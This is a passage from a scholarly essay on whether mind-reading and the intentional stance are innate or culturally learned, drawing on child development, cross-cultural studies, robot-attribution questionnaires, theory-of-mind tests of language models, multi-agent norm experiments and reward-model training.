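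Heyes and Frith propose that infants are born with mechanisms for implicit mind-reading, which give them accurate expectations about behaviour. They see explicit mind-reading, which includes reasoning and talking about what others think, as a cultural skill that adults pass on through verbal instruction. Heyes (2018) later extended this kind of explanation to imitation and language in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*.

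Much of the evidence for teaching comes from studies of how adults talk to children about mental states. Parents can teach without knowing it. Heyes thinks they introduce children to mental states that are easy to understand before harder ones, and explain in conversation what words like "think" refer to.

*The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003) reports an experiment showing that conversation can help three-year-olds understand false beliefs. Over three sessions, some children talked with an adult about deceptive objects, which look like one thing but are really another. Others practised sentences with one clause inside another, such as "Anna thinks that the keys are in the drawer", without the objects. Both groups improved at false-belief tasks. Children who saw the objects without any talk did not improve.

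The conversations about deceptive objects helped even though the adults used no words for mental states. This counts against a strict version of Slors's view, on which talk about beliefs is what matters. Talking about how one thing can look different from different points of view may be enough.

In *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, Strickland and Jacob reject the comparison between mind-reading and reading. Their main argument is that people cannot acquire mind-reading through cultural learning, because cultural learning depends on it. They say a pupil can learn from a teacher's words or gestures only if she recognises that the teacher means to tell her something, and recognising this is already mind-reading.

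Heyes replied that animals and people learn a great deal from one another when nobody intends to teach. She is optimistic that children can learn from teaching, and perhaps even learn language, before they can read minds. She called her account a bootstrapping story, in which a child uses simple abilities to build more complex ones, and said this can look circular from a distance.

The circularity argument is weaker than it looks, because "mind-reading" covers very different abilities. To learn from someone who is pointing at a dog, a child may need to see that the person wants to show her something, but she does not need to know that people can be wrong about where things are. Recognising goals could therefore make teaching possible, and teaching could help children understand that people can be wrong. Strickland and Jacob also thought that infants already understand false beliefs, but they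 wrote before the many failures to replicate the infant experiments.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a different objection. To understand "Leila believes that the cat is on the mat", someone has to represent another person's representation of the world. He says he has never seen an account of how a creature without this ability could learn it, and he compares the idea to teaching an animal that sees only in black and white to see colours. He accepts that language greatly improves the ability in creatures that already have it.

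The experiments don't settle this disagreement. The three-year-olds might have learned to represent beliefs, or the training might have helped them use an ability they already had. Both explanations are also possible for the Nicaraguan signers who improved as adults. Sperber can say that the early signers always had the capacity but had little practice using it, and a picture test cannot easily rule this out.

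Strickland and Jacob also point out that writing is about 5,000 years old and many societies have done without it, whereas no known culture consists of healthy adults who cannot ascribe beliefs, intentions and desires. The first signers and the homesigners are nearly an exception for beliefs. But they are small groups without access to an existing language, and their hearing neighbours did better, so they do not show that a whole culture could lack the ability.

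They also object that reading reuses brain areas that evolved for recognising objects and faces, and that there is no similar evidence for mind-reading. Heyes answered that any complex mechanism must be built from older parts, and that knowing which parts would not tell us whether genes or culture had put them together.

According to BSPS's *Explaining Human Mind-Reading*, theories that treat mind-reading as purely innate struggle to explain why it varies between cultures and is so often inaccurate, while theories based on cultural learning have the opposite problem.

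In his version of the proposal, Frith accepts Apperly and Butterfill's idea of an early system for tracking minds and a later, more flexible one. In his reply to Strickland and Jacob, he pointed to autistic adults who pass the usual tests of false belief but do not look ahead to where a mistaken person will go. Infants seem to look ahead but fail the usual tests, as one would expect if the two kinds of test depend on different mechanisms. On this account culture shapes only the later system, so Slors might be right about explaining people in terms of beliefs but wrong about anticipating what they will do.

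### Societies that say other minds cannot be known

In 1998 the psychologist Angeline Lillard reviewed ethnographic evidence that cultures differ in how they talk about minds. Heyes says such evidence made her take seriously the possibility that the modern Western theory of mind is not standard for all people. In many Pacific societies, for example, people hold that it is impossible, or at least very difficult, to know what others think or feel. Anthropologists call this view the opacity of other minds.

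People who say that nobody can know what a neighbour is thinking still assume that the neighbour is thinking something, so their doctrine supports the view that the intentional stance is a local custom less strongly than it first appears to. The doctrine concerns how much people can know, or perhaps how much they may properly claim to know. A person can refuse to guess aloud at a neighbour's motives and still act on a guess about them, for example by locking the door when he comes round.

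Frith makes a similar distinction between predicting and explaining. He thinks people use implicit mind-reading to predict what someone will do from moment to moment, and explicit mind-reading mainly to explain and justify actions. What counts as a good explanation depends partly on culture. He therefore expects children in societies with a doctrine of opacity to have difficulty with tests that require them to talk about thoughts, but not with tests that only measure their expectations.

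He cites evidence of this kind from Japan, where children pass spoken false-belief tests later than Western children do. When researchers asked Japanese children why a character had looked for his chocolate in the wrong place, they tended to mention where the chocolate was or what he had promised, instead of what he thought. But when the children could answer by pointing to what the character would do, they showed no delay. They seem to have understood him well enough to predict his mistake, but to have preferred explanations that didn't mention his thoughts.

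The order in which children learn to talk about minds also varies. In 2011, Ameneh Shahaeian and colleagues compared children in Iran and Australia. Australian children usually understood that two people can hold different opinions before they understood that someone who has not seen something may not know about it. Iranian children usually learned these in the opposite order, as Chinese children do. Strickland and Jacob reasonably reply that both groups end up with the same basic abilities.

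Tests that don't mention beliefs make it easier to compare abilities. In 2005 the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and colleagues showed moving figures on a screen to adults in Germany and to Shuar adults, who live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Both groups could tell from the movement alone whether the figures were, for example, chasing or fighting. The two groups lead very different lives, so the result suggests that reading simple intentions from movement doesn't depend on growing up in a Western culture. It is weaker evidence about complicated beliefs, which rarely show in how someone moves.

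Barrett and a larger group of colleagues reported much greater differences in 2016, when they asked people in ten societies to make moral judgements about harmful acts. In some societies, people judged an act much more harshly if the person had meant to do harm, while in others intent mattered far less.

People can give intentions little weight and still be able to detect them. Many countries fine drivers for speeding whether or not they meant to speed, even though the officials who issue the fines know that drivers have intentions. A community may likewise care more about repairing harm than about what the person who caused it was thinking.

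These comparisons suggest that cultures differ more in how people talk about minds and use their conclusions about them than in whether people can recognise a goal. That fits Dennett's view of the stance as a way of predicting behaviour, because people can predict silently. Slors can still say that explaining people in terms of their beliefs, and blaming them for those beliefs, are practices people have to learn. But if he means to include prediction, he needs to explain why it varies so much less across cultures.

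### Questionnaires about robots

Adults who routinely attribute beliefs to one another still have to decide whether to attribute them to a machine. Since about 2007, researchers have studied when people adopt the intentional stance towards robots. Datteri (2026) reviews their methods in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* and argues that most measure only half of the stance.

In an early experiment, Kazunori Terada and colleagues described Dennett's three stances to people and asked which best suited a motorised wheelchair, which looked nothing like a person. People chose the intentional stance more often when the chair reacted to them than when it moved at regular intervals.

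Serena Marchesi and colleagues developed the most elaborate questionnaire, the InStance test, in 2019. It has 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub. In one, iCub is playing cards and leans towards its opponent's hand while he looks away. Participants move a slider between two descriptions, one that iCub was trying to cheat and the other that it had briefly lost its balance. The researchers score each answer from 0 to 100, with higher scores for answers closer to the description that mentions mental states, and average the scores.

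Datteri notes several difficulties with these answers. People may hide what they think because they don't want to seem naive. They may also describe the robot as cheating without believing that it really wants to. Some of the supposedly mechanical descriptions may also attribute mental states to the robot. For instance, the test treats "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements" as mechanical, but a robot that tracks a hand arguably has an internal representation of where the hand is.

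Datteri's main objection is that none of the questions asks whether people expect the robot to act rationally on its beliefs and desires, though prediction from the intentional stance depends on that expectation. He imagines a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery is low. Two observers agree that it wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. One expects it to do whatever is most rational given those states. The other has only learned that the robot turns towards the kitchen when it has this desire and belief. She may also have learned that it sometimes spins round and stops, in which case she expects it to do so again whether or not that is rational.

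Both observers might choose the same descriptions on a questionnaire, even though only one has adopted the intentional stance. An experimenter could tell them apart by blocking the usual route to the kitchen. The observer who assumes rationality will expect the robot to look for another route, while the one who relies on the rule has no particular reason to expect this. The difference also matters to a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car. Believing that the car does not want to hurt her is a poor reason to step into the road unless she also expects it to act on that desire.

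Conversely, people can treat a system as rational without thinking that it has mental states. Datteri's example is the psychologist John Anderson's method of rational analysis, in which an investigator specifies a system's goal, describes its environment and limits, and calculates the best behaviour. She can apply this to a thermostat by assigning it the goal of keeping the room within a range of temperatures, without supposing that it wants anything. This resembles how Csibra and Gergely think one-year-olds explain actions. Datteri suggests adapting the infant experiment with the circle and the obstacle to test what adults expect of robots.

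Datteri is right that attributing mental states is different from expecting rational behaviour. But if the two were completely separate, someone attributing mental states to a robot would have to learn a new rule for every combination of belief and desire. She could not predict what the robot would do in a situation she had never seen, and such predictions are the main advantage of the intentional stance. Another difficulty is that Dennett declines to define rationality, so an experimenter has to choose a narrow definition, such as taking the shortest clear path, and the results will apply only to that definition.

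People may also change stance from one moment to the next. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, use Dennett's distinction to explain why people regard social robots as mere artefacts and yet interact with them as if they were real agents. Someone can adopt the design stance when buying a robot and the intentional stance when talking to it without contradicting herself. But a slider lets her give only one answer, so a middle score could mean that she was unsure or that she readily uses both stances.

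Thierry Chaminade and colleagues (2012) looked for signs of the stance in the brain by scanning people while they played rock, paper, scissors against a person, a humanoid robot and a random number generator. They told the players that the robot was intelligent and had a strategy for winning. Some of the areas that people use in thinking about other minds responded only to the human opponent. This may mean that the players did not treat the robot as an agent, or that they predicted its moves differently. Datteri objects that players who were told about a strategy did not necessarily attribute mental states or rationality to the robot.

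### Three videos about language models

How other people describe a machine may also affect how someone thinks of it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*. In November 2024 they recruited 489 adults in the United States who had no specialist knowledge of AI, and randomly assigned each person to watch either no video or one of three videos that described the same technology differently. They analysed the answers of 470 people after excluding those who had rushed or failed an attention check.

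Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator and the same introduction to how language models learn from data. They differed in one section, which the researchers based on Dennett's stances. The "machine" video explained the mechanism that produces the text, the "tool" video explained what the models are useful for, and the "companion" video presented them as possible social partners with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

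The researchers sorted the capacities into three categories according to how people's ratings varied together. The average ratings were:

| Capacities | Companion video | All other participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each, but hardly affected the physiological ones. The other two videos did not raise the ratings. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so people were not just repeating what the narrator had said, although they may have guessed from the video what kind of answer to give.

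Most participants still rated the models low on the capacities closest to having goals. The statistical analysis grouped "having intentions" and "holding beliefs" with free will and self-awareness in the emotional category, which averaged 2.15 out of 7 even after the companion video. The video made people less reluctant to attribute such capacities to language models, but most were still not persuaded that the models have a rich mental life.

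Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video had about the same effect as before, although the public had probably become more familiar with language models. Average ratings across the ten capacities fell slightly, from 3.86 to 3.70, mainly because people credited the models with less cognitive ability.

This time the participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, so some had both faults, some had one and some had neither. Participants agreed with Theta about 75 per cent of the time overall, and this rate did not differ significantly according to which video they had seen. Those who had watched the machine video agreed less often with answers that contradicted themselves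 (57 per cent, compared with 62 per cent among all participants).

People who regarded the models as more like minds therefore did not rely on them more, and in the first experiment they did not trust them more either. The tool video group rated its trust in the models' output at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for the companion group. Using Theta weakened the effect of the companion video. Among people who had watched that video, the average cognitive rating was 5.41 for those who rated the models after the questions and 5.83 for those who rated them before.

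These experiments are good evidence about what leads people to attribute mental capacities to language models, at least immediately after a short video, but they do not show whether the attributions are correct. All the groups in the first experiment rated the same kind of system, and the video could change their opinions without changing the models. By Dennett's criterion, whether a model has goals depends on how well the intentional stance would predict its behaviour, and nobody in either experiment had to predict what a model would do. Someone who rated a model's intentions at 1 might still have predicted its behaviour very well by asking what it was trying to achieve.

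## Tests of whether language models can attribute beliefs and follow norms

Researchers have studied which mental capacities people attribute to language models, and have also tested whether the models can attribute beliefs to people. On Slors's account, attributors ascribe beliefs to one another and have learned the norms their community uses to correct them. Language models now do well on many tests of belief attribution, though with some strange gaps. The evidence that they can learn a community's norms is much weaker.

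### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

Most tests of belief attribution are written versions of the false-belief tasks that psychologists give to children. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn whose label says "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. After reading the label, she should expect chocolate, although the reader knows the bag contains popcorn.

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave this story to GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's best models. When the model had to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent. When the sentence was about what Sam sees on opening the bag, it gave "popcorn" 100 per cent, so it was not just repeating the label. Kosinski concluded that the model did about as well as nine-year-old children on such tasks. He argued that we must either accept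 that such models have a theory of mind or doubt the tests we use on people.

Ullman (2023) rejected this choice in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He altered small details of the story in ways that should have changed what Sam believes, such as making the bag transparent plastic, but GPT-3.5's answers hardly changed.

| Change to the story | What Sam should expect | Probability of "chocolate" |
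| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing in particular | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

In another of Kosinski's stories, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. But when Ullman asked where Mark thought the cat was, the model gave "basket" a probability of 99 per cent, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

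Ullman thinks failures like these should count for more than the average score. A machine that answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but fails at 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply, even though its score is over 99 per cent. His own testing supports this view. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn" as the snack Sam was delighted to have found. An earlier version of his paper reported the opposite because an extra space in the story had changed the answer, which would not happen with a reader who understood the story.

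Later tests covered more models and more kinds of story. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared people with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT* reports that people and models got almost every false-belief question right, and that GPT-4 was better than people at recognising irony. The two GPT models had trouble with faux pas stories, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Llama 2 did at least as well as people on these stories, but perhaps only because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story said.

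Kosinski's 2024 study used 40 newly written tasks, since the models had probably seen the older ones in training. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

### Altered stories and newer models

By 2025, developers were training models to write out their reasoning before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested such models on new stories based on Ullman's alterations. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini got most of them right.

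Claude did worse with its reasoning switched off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". Claude first answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had put the toys there himself. De Haan and colleagues conclude from such cases that reasoning makes models more reliable at something they could already do.

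Every model still failed on two kinds of alteration. In one, the containers are transparent. In the other, the object is on something instead of inside it, so anyone who comes into the room can see it. For example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase while Adu is out. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude classified this as a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

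De Haan and colleagues argue that these alterations are not trivial, because a person would solve the altered stories by picturing the scene. This has some support from experiments described in *Understanding Large Language Models*, in which models made far fewer errors on Ullman's stories when the text stated the physical facts explicitly. The models may therefore be able to infer what a character believes from what the character can see, but fail to work out what the character can see.

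This is a fair defence, but the models still lack something an attributor needs. Dennett's attributor works out what someone believes partly from what that person can see, as Kano's apes seemed to do with the barrier. A model that has to be told that people can see through glass would often get people's beliefs wrong.

Some models also assume that people are wrong when they are right, which is the opposite of a young child's mistake. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on which OpenAI's o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36 per cent of those about true beliefs. The older GPT-4o scored 38.5 per cent on false beliefs and 80.5 per cent on true ones. A model would produce o1-preview's pattern if it usually assumed that anyone who had left the room was mistaken. With more reasoning effort, o1 improved from 37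 to 49 per cent on true beliefs, but the smaller o3-mini fell from 65.5 to 28.5 per cent.

Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so some of the failures may be out of date. The results still show that researchers need to test true and false beliefs together, because o1-preview would have seemed perfect if tested only on false beliefs.

### Using beliefs to choose an action

An attributor should also be able to use what it knows about someone's beliefs. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested this by asking models to bring about a set of beliefs in characters. The models could not talk to the characters and could only move people in and out of rooms, move objects and change an object's state.

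Suppose a model has to make Olivia believe that the keys are in the drawer when they are in the cupboard. It can bring her into the room, put the keys in the drawer, send her out and then move them to the cupboard. Harder goals involved one person's beliefs about another's, or combined up to three such goals. The researchers set each of 120 goals in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks.

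GPT-5 succeeded at about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the 40 human participants. People were more consistent across settings. The comparison is approximate because people dragged pictures around a screen while the models issued commands, and because the researchers excluded anyone who failed two simple practice tasks.

They also turned each task into questions about a finished story, to see whether acting was harder than answering. Acting was much harder for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On false-belief tasks, its odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it only had to answer. GPT-5 did about equally well at both.

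All the models did better at producing true beliefs than false ones. So did the human participants, because giving someone a false belief requires controlling what she doesn't see as well as what she does. Slater and colleagues call the models' result a positive sign for safety, but that seems too hopeful, since it tells us little about whether a model would avoid deceiving people.

These tasks cover only part of what Dennett's attributor does. The characters never act on their own, so the model has to predict what they will believe but not what they will do. For the simplest goals, the model would only need to track where each person last saw an object, as in a minimal theory of mind, but goals about what one person thinks another believes require more.

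### What models represent about other people's beliefs

A model could answer a false-belief question by tracking what each character believes, or by using a shortcut that works for most stories in which someone leaves the room. Researchers have examined models' internal workings to distinguish these two possibilities.

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each position. A linear probe is a formula, w · h + b, where h is one of these lists and researchers fit w and b to many examples. They might choose w and b so that the result is positive when a character in a story believes a statement and negative when she doesn't. If the probe also works on new stories, h contains information about the characters' beliefs.

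*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 paper in which Zhu and colleagues studied two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The researchers could read off what a story's main character believed separately from what was true in the story, so both kinds of information were present in the model at the same time. They also found evidence that larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, represent beliefs more reliably.

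A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, even though her bones don't use that information. The probe may also have detected something that usually goes with the belief, such as whether the character was in the room when the object moved.

To test whether the model uses this information, researchers can change h while the model is running, for example by adding a multiple of w, and see whether the answer changes. When Zhu and colleagues did this, it had a large effect on the models' answers to false-belief questions. This is better evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that these internal states affect what the model says. But the change may also have disturbed other processing in the model, and the experiment cannot show whether the model represents a belief or only a record of what the character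 has seen.

Being able to read two facts separately from a model also doesn't mean that the model stores them in separate places. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) attributes the difference between belief and reality to how a model routes information to a shared slot.

People disagree about whether such details matter. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to an unclear standard. Some researchers want models to match people's behaviour, while others want them to match the computations that produce it. Ullman took the second view in 2023, arguing that a test could be valid for children and still prove little about a machine, because we have independent reasons to think children and machines work differently. For Dennett, good predictions across a wide range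 of cases would be enough. On his view, a shortcut that fails still matters because it leads to bad predictions.

### How a group of models settles on a name

Slors could accept all these results and say that the models still lack norms. Some researchers have therefore put groups of models together to see whether shared ways of acting develop.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes a naming game played by 24 copies of the same model. In each turn, two randomly chosen copies each pick a "name" from a list of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if they pick the same letter and lose 50 if they don't. Each copy can see only its own last five turns, and nobody tells it that it belongs to a larger group.

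At first the copies mostly fail to match. If they choose at random, they match one time in ten, so each can expect to lose 35 points (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35). If a share p of the group uses a letter, the expected score for choosing it is 100p − 50(1 − p), or 150p − 50, so once one letter becomes slightly more popular than the others, choosing it gives the highest expected score. Three of the four models tested settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round across the population. The oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

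The groups systematically favoured some letters over others. In a version with only the letters Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with no memory of earlier turns chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, close enough to half that the difference could be luck. By the third turn they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time. The copies reacted differently to the same kind of failure depending on which letter they had tried first. This small imbalance grew as they played one another, so testing a single copy at the start would not have revealed the group's preference.

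Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn the convention. It took between 2 per cent of the group (one copy in a population of 48) and 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. In similar experiments with people, about a quarter of the group was enough.

These groups developed a convention that nobody had chosen for them, but it is not yet a norm in Brandom's sense. When a copy picks the wrong letter, it and its partner both lose points, but neither treats the other as having done something incorrect.

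The result also depended on the instructions more than it might appear to. The experimenters described the game to the model, told it that a player wanted to score as many points as possible given what the other player did, and asked it to predict that player's next move. They then used the prediction as the move. In effect, they asked each copy to take the intentional stance towards the player whose moves it was determining.

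### Conforming to be right and conforming to be accepted

People go along with a group for different reasons. Someone may follow a crowd out of a station because she thinks they know where the exit is. She may also praise a film she disliked because her friends enjoyed it. Psychologists call the first informational conformity and the second normative conformity. Only normative conformity suggests that she cares whether the group approves of her.

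Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tried to separate these in six models. They told each model it was at a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple. The model had a private preference for one fruit, but the colleagues it had asked all preferred the other. Since neither fruit was correct, the model had little to learn from its colleagues' preferences.

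The researchers then varied one sentence, which said either that everyone would see how the model had voted or that the ballot was secret. Four of the six models were more likely to change their vote when it was public. GPT-5.1 did so only if the vote would also count towards a performance review or if the model would keep working with the same people. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, never conformed. To test informational conformity, the researchers added that the colleagues had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. Five models then followed their colleagues more often.

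Irrelevant details also influenced the models. In another test, the researchers gave them a record of past meetings in which most people had sided with one speaker. Four models became more likely to follow that speaker, and three also became more likely to follow a stranger whose shirt was the same colour as the speaker's.

The difference between public and secret votes is evidence that these models respond to social pressure described in a text. It is weaker evidence that they want acceptance, because the models were trained on a great deal of text about meetings, and a model that only predicted how a person would vote would also produce this pattern.

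Bito and colleagues looked for evidence of two different mechanisms in the internal states of Llama 3.1 70B. They measured how these states changed when the vote became public and how they changed when the colleagues in the scenario had seen the room. In the earlier layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. This difference may only reflect the subject matter, because one pair of prompts differed in what it said about ballots and the other in what it said about walls and lighting. A better test would compare several wordings of each kind of pressure.

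### Shared behaviour without a shared norm

*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) argues that matching behaviour alone can never establish a norm. Members of a group may act alike because they imitate one another, because the behaviour benefits them, or because they think they ought to. Following the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, the paper says that a norm also requires expectations about what others typically do and about what one should do.

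They tested this with a game in which cooperating helps the group but lowers a player's own payoff. Four players start with 10 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.6 and divide it equally. If a player contributes c tokens and the group contributes C in total, the player ends with 10 − c + 0.4C. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 16 tokens, but a player who keeps all 10 while the others contribute everything ends with 22.

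Twelve agents, each run by a small language model, played 20 rounds in groups of four. After each round, the experimenters privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what was acceptable. The agents came to agree on both, though more closely on what was typical. An agent that had contributed less than it called acceptable tended to raise its next contribution by about 0.2 tokens for each token of shortfall. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, perhaps because it gave no answer a quarter of the time when asked what was acceptable.

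This comes closer to a norm than the naming game does, because the agents reported a standard and moved towards it. They also gave lower ratings to members who had contributed less. But the instructions had told them that they could adjust to "what seems to be expected in the group", and the rating form asked them to approve or disapprove of each partner. The agents also saw their own earlier answers about expectations before choosing again, which raised contributions in all four model families. Muralidharan and colleagues warn that the reports depend on the prompt and are not direct evidence of what the model represents internally.

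Learning an unfamiliar norm is a more demanding test, because the model cannot rely on what it has read. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) made up rules such as always replacing the word "because" with "brimble". A small model played a newcomer who discussed exam questions with two agents that already followed the rule. If the newcomer broke the rule, they answered only "No response." The newcomer did better on the questions when the other agents shared their reasoning, so it had a good reason to learn the rule.

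Remembering earlier discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the community's rule, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet. The newcomer learned more when they added a separate step where a model edited its replies to fit the rule. But the editing model often copied members' habits that were not rules. In one community, the only requirement was to include a certain symbol, but individual members also had habits such as using a second symbol or the words "side" and "velmish". One model described a rule that required both symbols and both words.

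Wynn and colleagues then made copying a disadvantage by limiting replies to 200 words and giving some members habits such as writing a sonnet before answering. The models kept copying, and they became less accurate and less able to follow the real rule. Preschool children also copy pointless actions, but they do it less when it puts them at a disadvantage.

With only two established members, it is easy to mistake one member's habit for a rule. However, one version of the editing step provided the information needed to tell them apart by comparing replies the community had accepted with replies it had refused. The models copied less in this version but still did not reliably separate habits from rules. They had picked up what the community's members did but not what those members enforced, and a participant in Brandom's or Slors's sense would have to know the difference.

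### A counterexample or a product of human practice?

A model that passes these tests can, under test conditions, work out what people in short stories believe or go along with a group it has read about. A pass does not show that anyone can hold the model to what it says, as Tom held Maya to her claim about the bus, or that the model could have gained the ability without human help.

One can still read the results as a counterexample to Slors's claim that only humans can adopt the intentional stance. GPT-5 was better than the human participants at arranging events so that people would form a specified belief. If adopting the stance means attributing beliefs and using those attributions successfully, GPT-5 seems to adopt it. Slors could set a higher standard, such as perfect performance on altered stories, but he would then have to check that ordinary people could meet it.

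One can also see the models as evidence for the importance of human practice, because they learned from a huge amount of writing in which people explain one another by what they think and want. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains how psychologists have used such models to test whether people could learn about minds from language alone. The psychologists compare people's answers to a false-belief task with the probabilities a model has learned from text. If those probabilities fully accounted for the answers, exposure to language could in principle be enough. In 2023, Sean Trott and colleagues found that GPT-3's responses depended partly on what a character knew, but less than people's did, and that its probabilities explained only part of people's behaviour. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) extends this work to 41 openly available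 models.

Both readings can be right, because "only humans can adopt the stance" and "the stance comes from human practices" are different claims. Language models are evidence against the first and are consistent with the second. They don't prove the second, because the fact that models learned from human practices doesn't show that this is the only way to learn, and the apes that anticipated a man's mistake did so without learning from text.

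The Nicaraguan homesigners lived in a community but had no shared language, and they struggled with false-belief tasks. Language models pass many of these tasks without living in a community. This suggests that the tasks depend more on language than on taking part in a community, although a written test favours a system trained on text.

A more direct test would train a model on text stripped of all talk of beliefs, desires and other mental states, leaving only descriptions of what people saw and did. If the model could still predict where a mistaken person would look, it would have learned to do so from people's behaviour, without their explanations of it.

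## Whether training on human text and work in institutions makes AI a participant

Priya buys a kettle from an online shop, and it arrives cracked. When she complains, a language-model agent replies. The agent can look up orders, read the shop's returns policy and issue payments. It checks her order and writes, "I'm sorry about that. I'll refund your £40 by Friday." Coming from a human clerk, this would be a promise, and Priya could demand an explanation if the money didn't arrive.

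One can apply Slors's account to this agent. On that account, participants in human practices have learned their responses because of the effects those responses had, and other people have done much of the teaching. They respond to fine differences in what people say and make. Brandom would also expect them to correct others and answer for their own commitments.

### Learning from the effects of a response

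A frog's tongue flick has ur-intentionality, or directedness without content, because natural selection preserved the response for its effects. Only one of the two ways the agent learned resembles this. Learning to predict text does not, because the agent's guesses had no effect on the text it read.

Training on scores comes closer. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, describe the usual procedure. People rank several answers to the same request, and developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives answer y to request x a score r(x, y). For each pair in which people preferred answer w to answer l, the training reduces the quantity

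−ln σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the reward model gives both answers the same score, this quantity is about 0.69. If it puts the preferred answer one point ahead, the quantity falls to about 0.31. When the developers then train the language model on these scores, they add a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Suppose people preferred replies that checked the order before promising money, and the agent now checks first because those replies scored well. The agent has then learned from the effects of its responses. In the earlier dispute, Hutto and Satne could exclude thermostats and guided missiles from ur-intentionality because those devices have learned nothing, but they could not exclude the agent for that reason.

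However, the agent was shaped by scores, and nobody in training got any money back, so its behaviour may be directed more at sounding helpful than at helping. The network also usually stays the same after Priya's conversation, whether or not she gets her £40 back. This needn't disqualify it, since a frog's inherited response doesn't change with each fly either.

### Other people as teachers

Almost everything the agent learned came from people, including the text, the rankings and the returns policy. Some researchers doubt that this is enough to teach anyone a language, because a child could not learn one just by listening to the radio. Children also see and touch things, move them around and get responses from their caregivers. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, replies that models are still useful for finding out how much of language one can learn from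 text alone. But on Slors's account, people must shape one another by interacting, and most of the people who wrote the training text were not interacting with the model.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that ranking a model's answers differs in kind from correcting a child, even though the people doing the ranking are responding to the model. A parent who says "That's a dog, not a cat" treats the child as having made a claim that the child must now defend or take back. Human feedback changes which outputs a model is likely to produce, and Sambrotta thinks it leaves the model outside this practice. *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* reaches the same conclusion. Arai and Tsugawa, by contrast, see human feedback as one way norms enter a model.

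Sambrotta is right that ranking two answers is a limited form of correction. The person ranking them may well prefer one because the other is false, but she doesn't ask the model for its reasons or hold it to its answer later. His account of the child is less convincing. Parents treat a one-year-old's "cat" as a claim long before she could defend it. If such treatment were enough to make her a participant, Priya would also make the agent a participant by insisting on her refund. If it isn't enough, the important difference is what the child later becomes able to do, and the style of training matters mainly because it helps her develop those abilities.

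### Telling a broken kettle from a dropped one

"It was cracked when I opened the box" and "It cracked when I dropped it" share several words, but only the first entitles Priya to a refund. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) explains how models came to respond to such differences. Earlier systems gave each word one fixed list of numbers, so "bank" had the same list in texts about rivers and texts about money. Newer models calculate a new list each time a word occurs by combining its list with those of the words around it.

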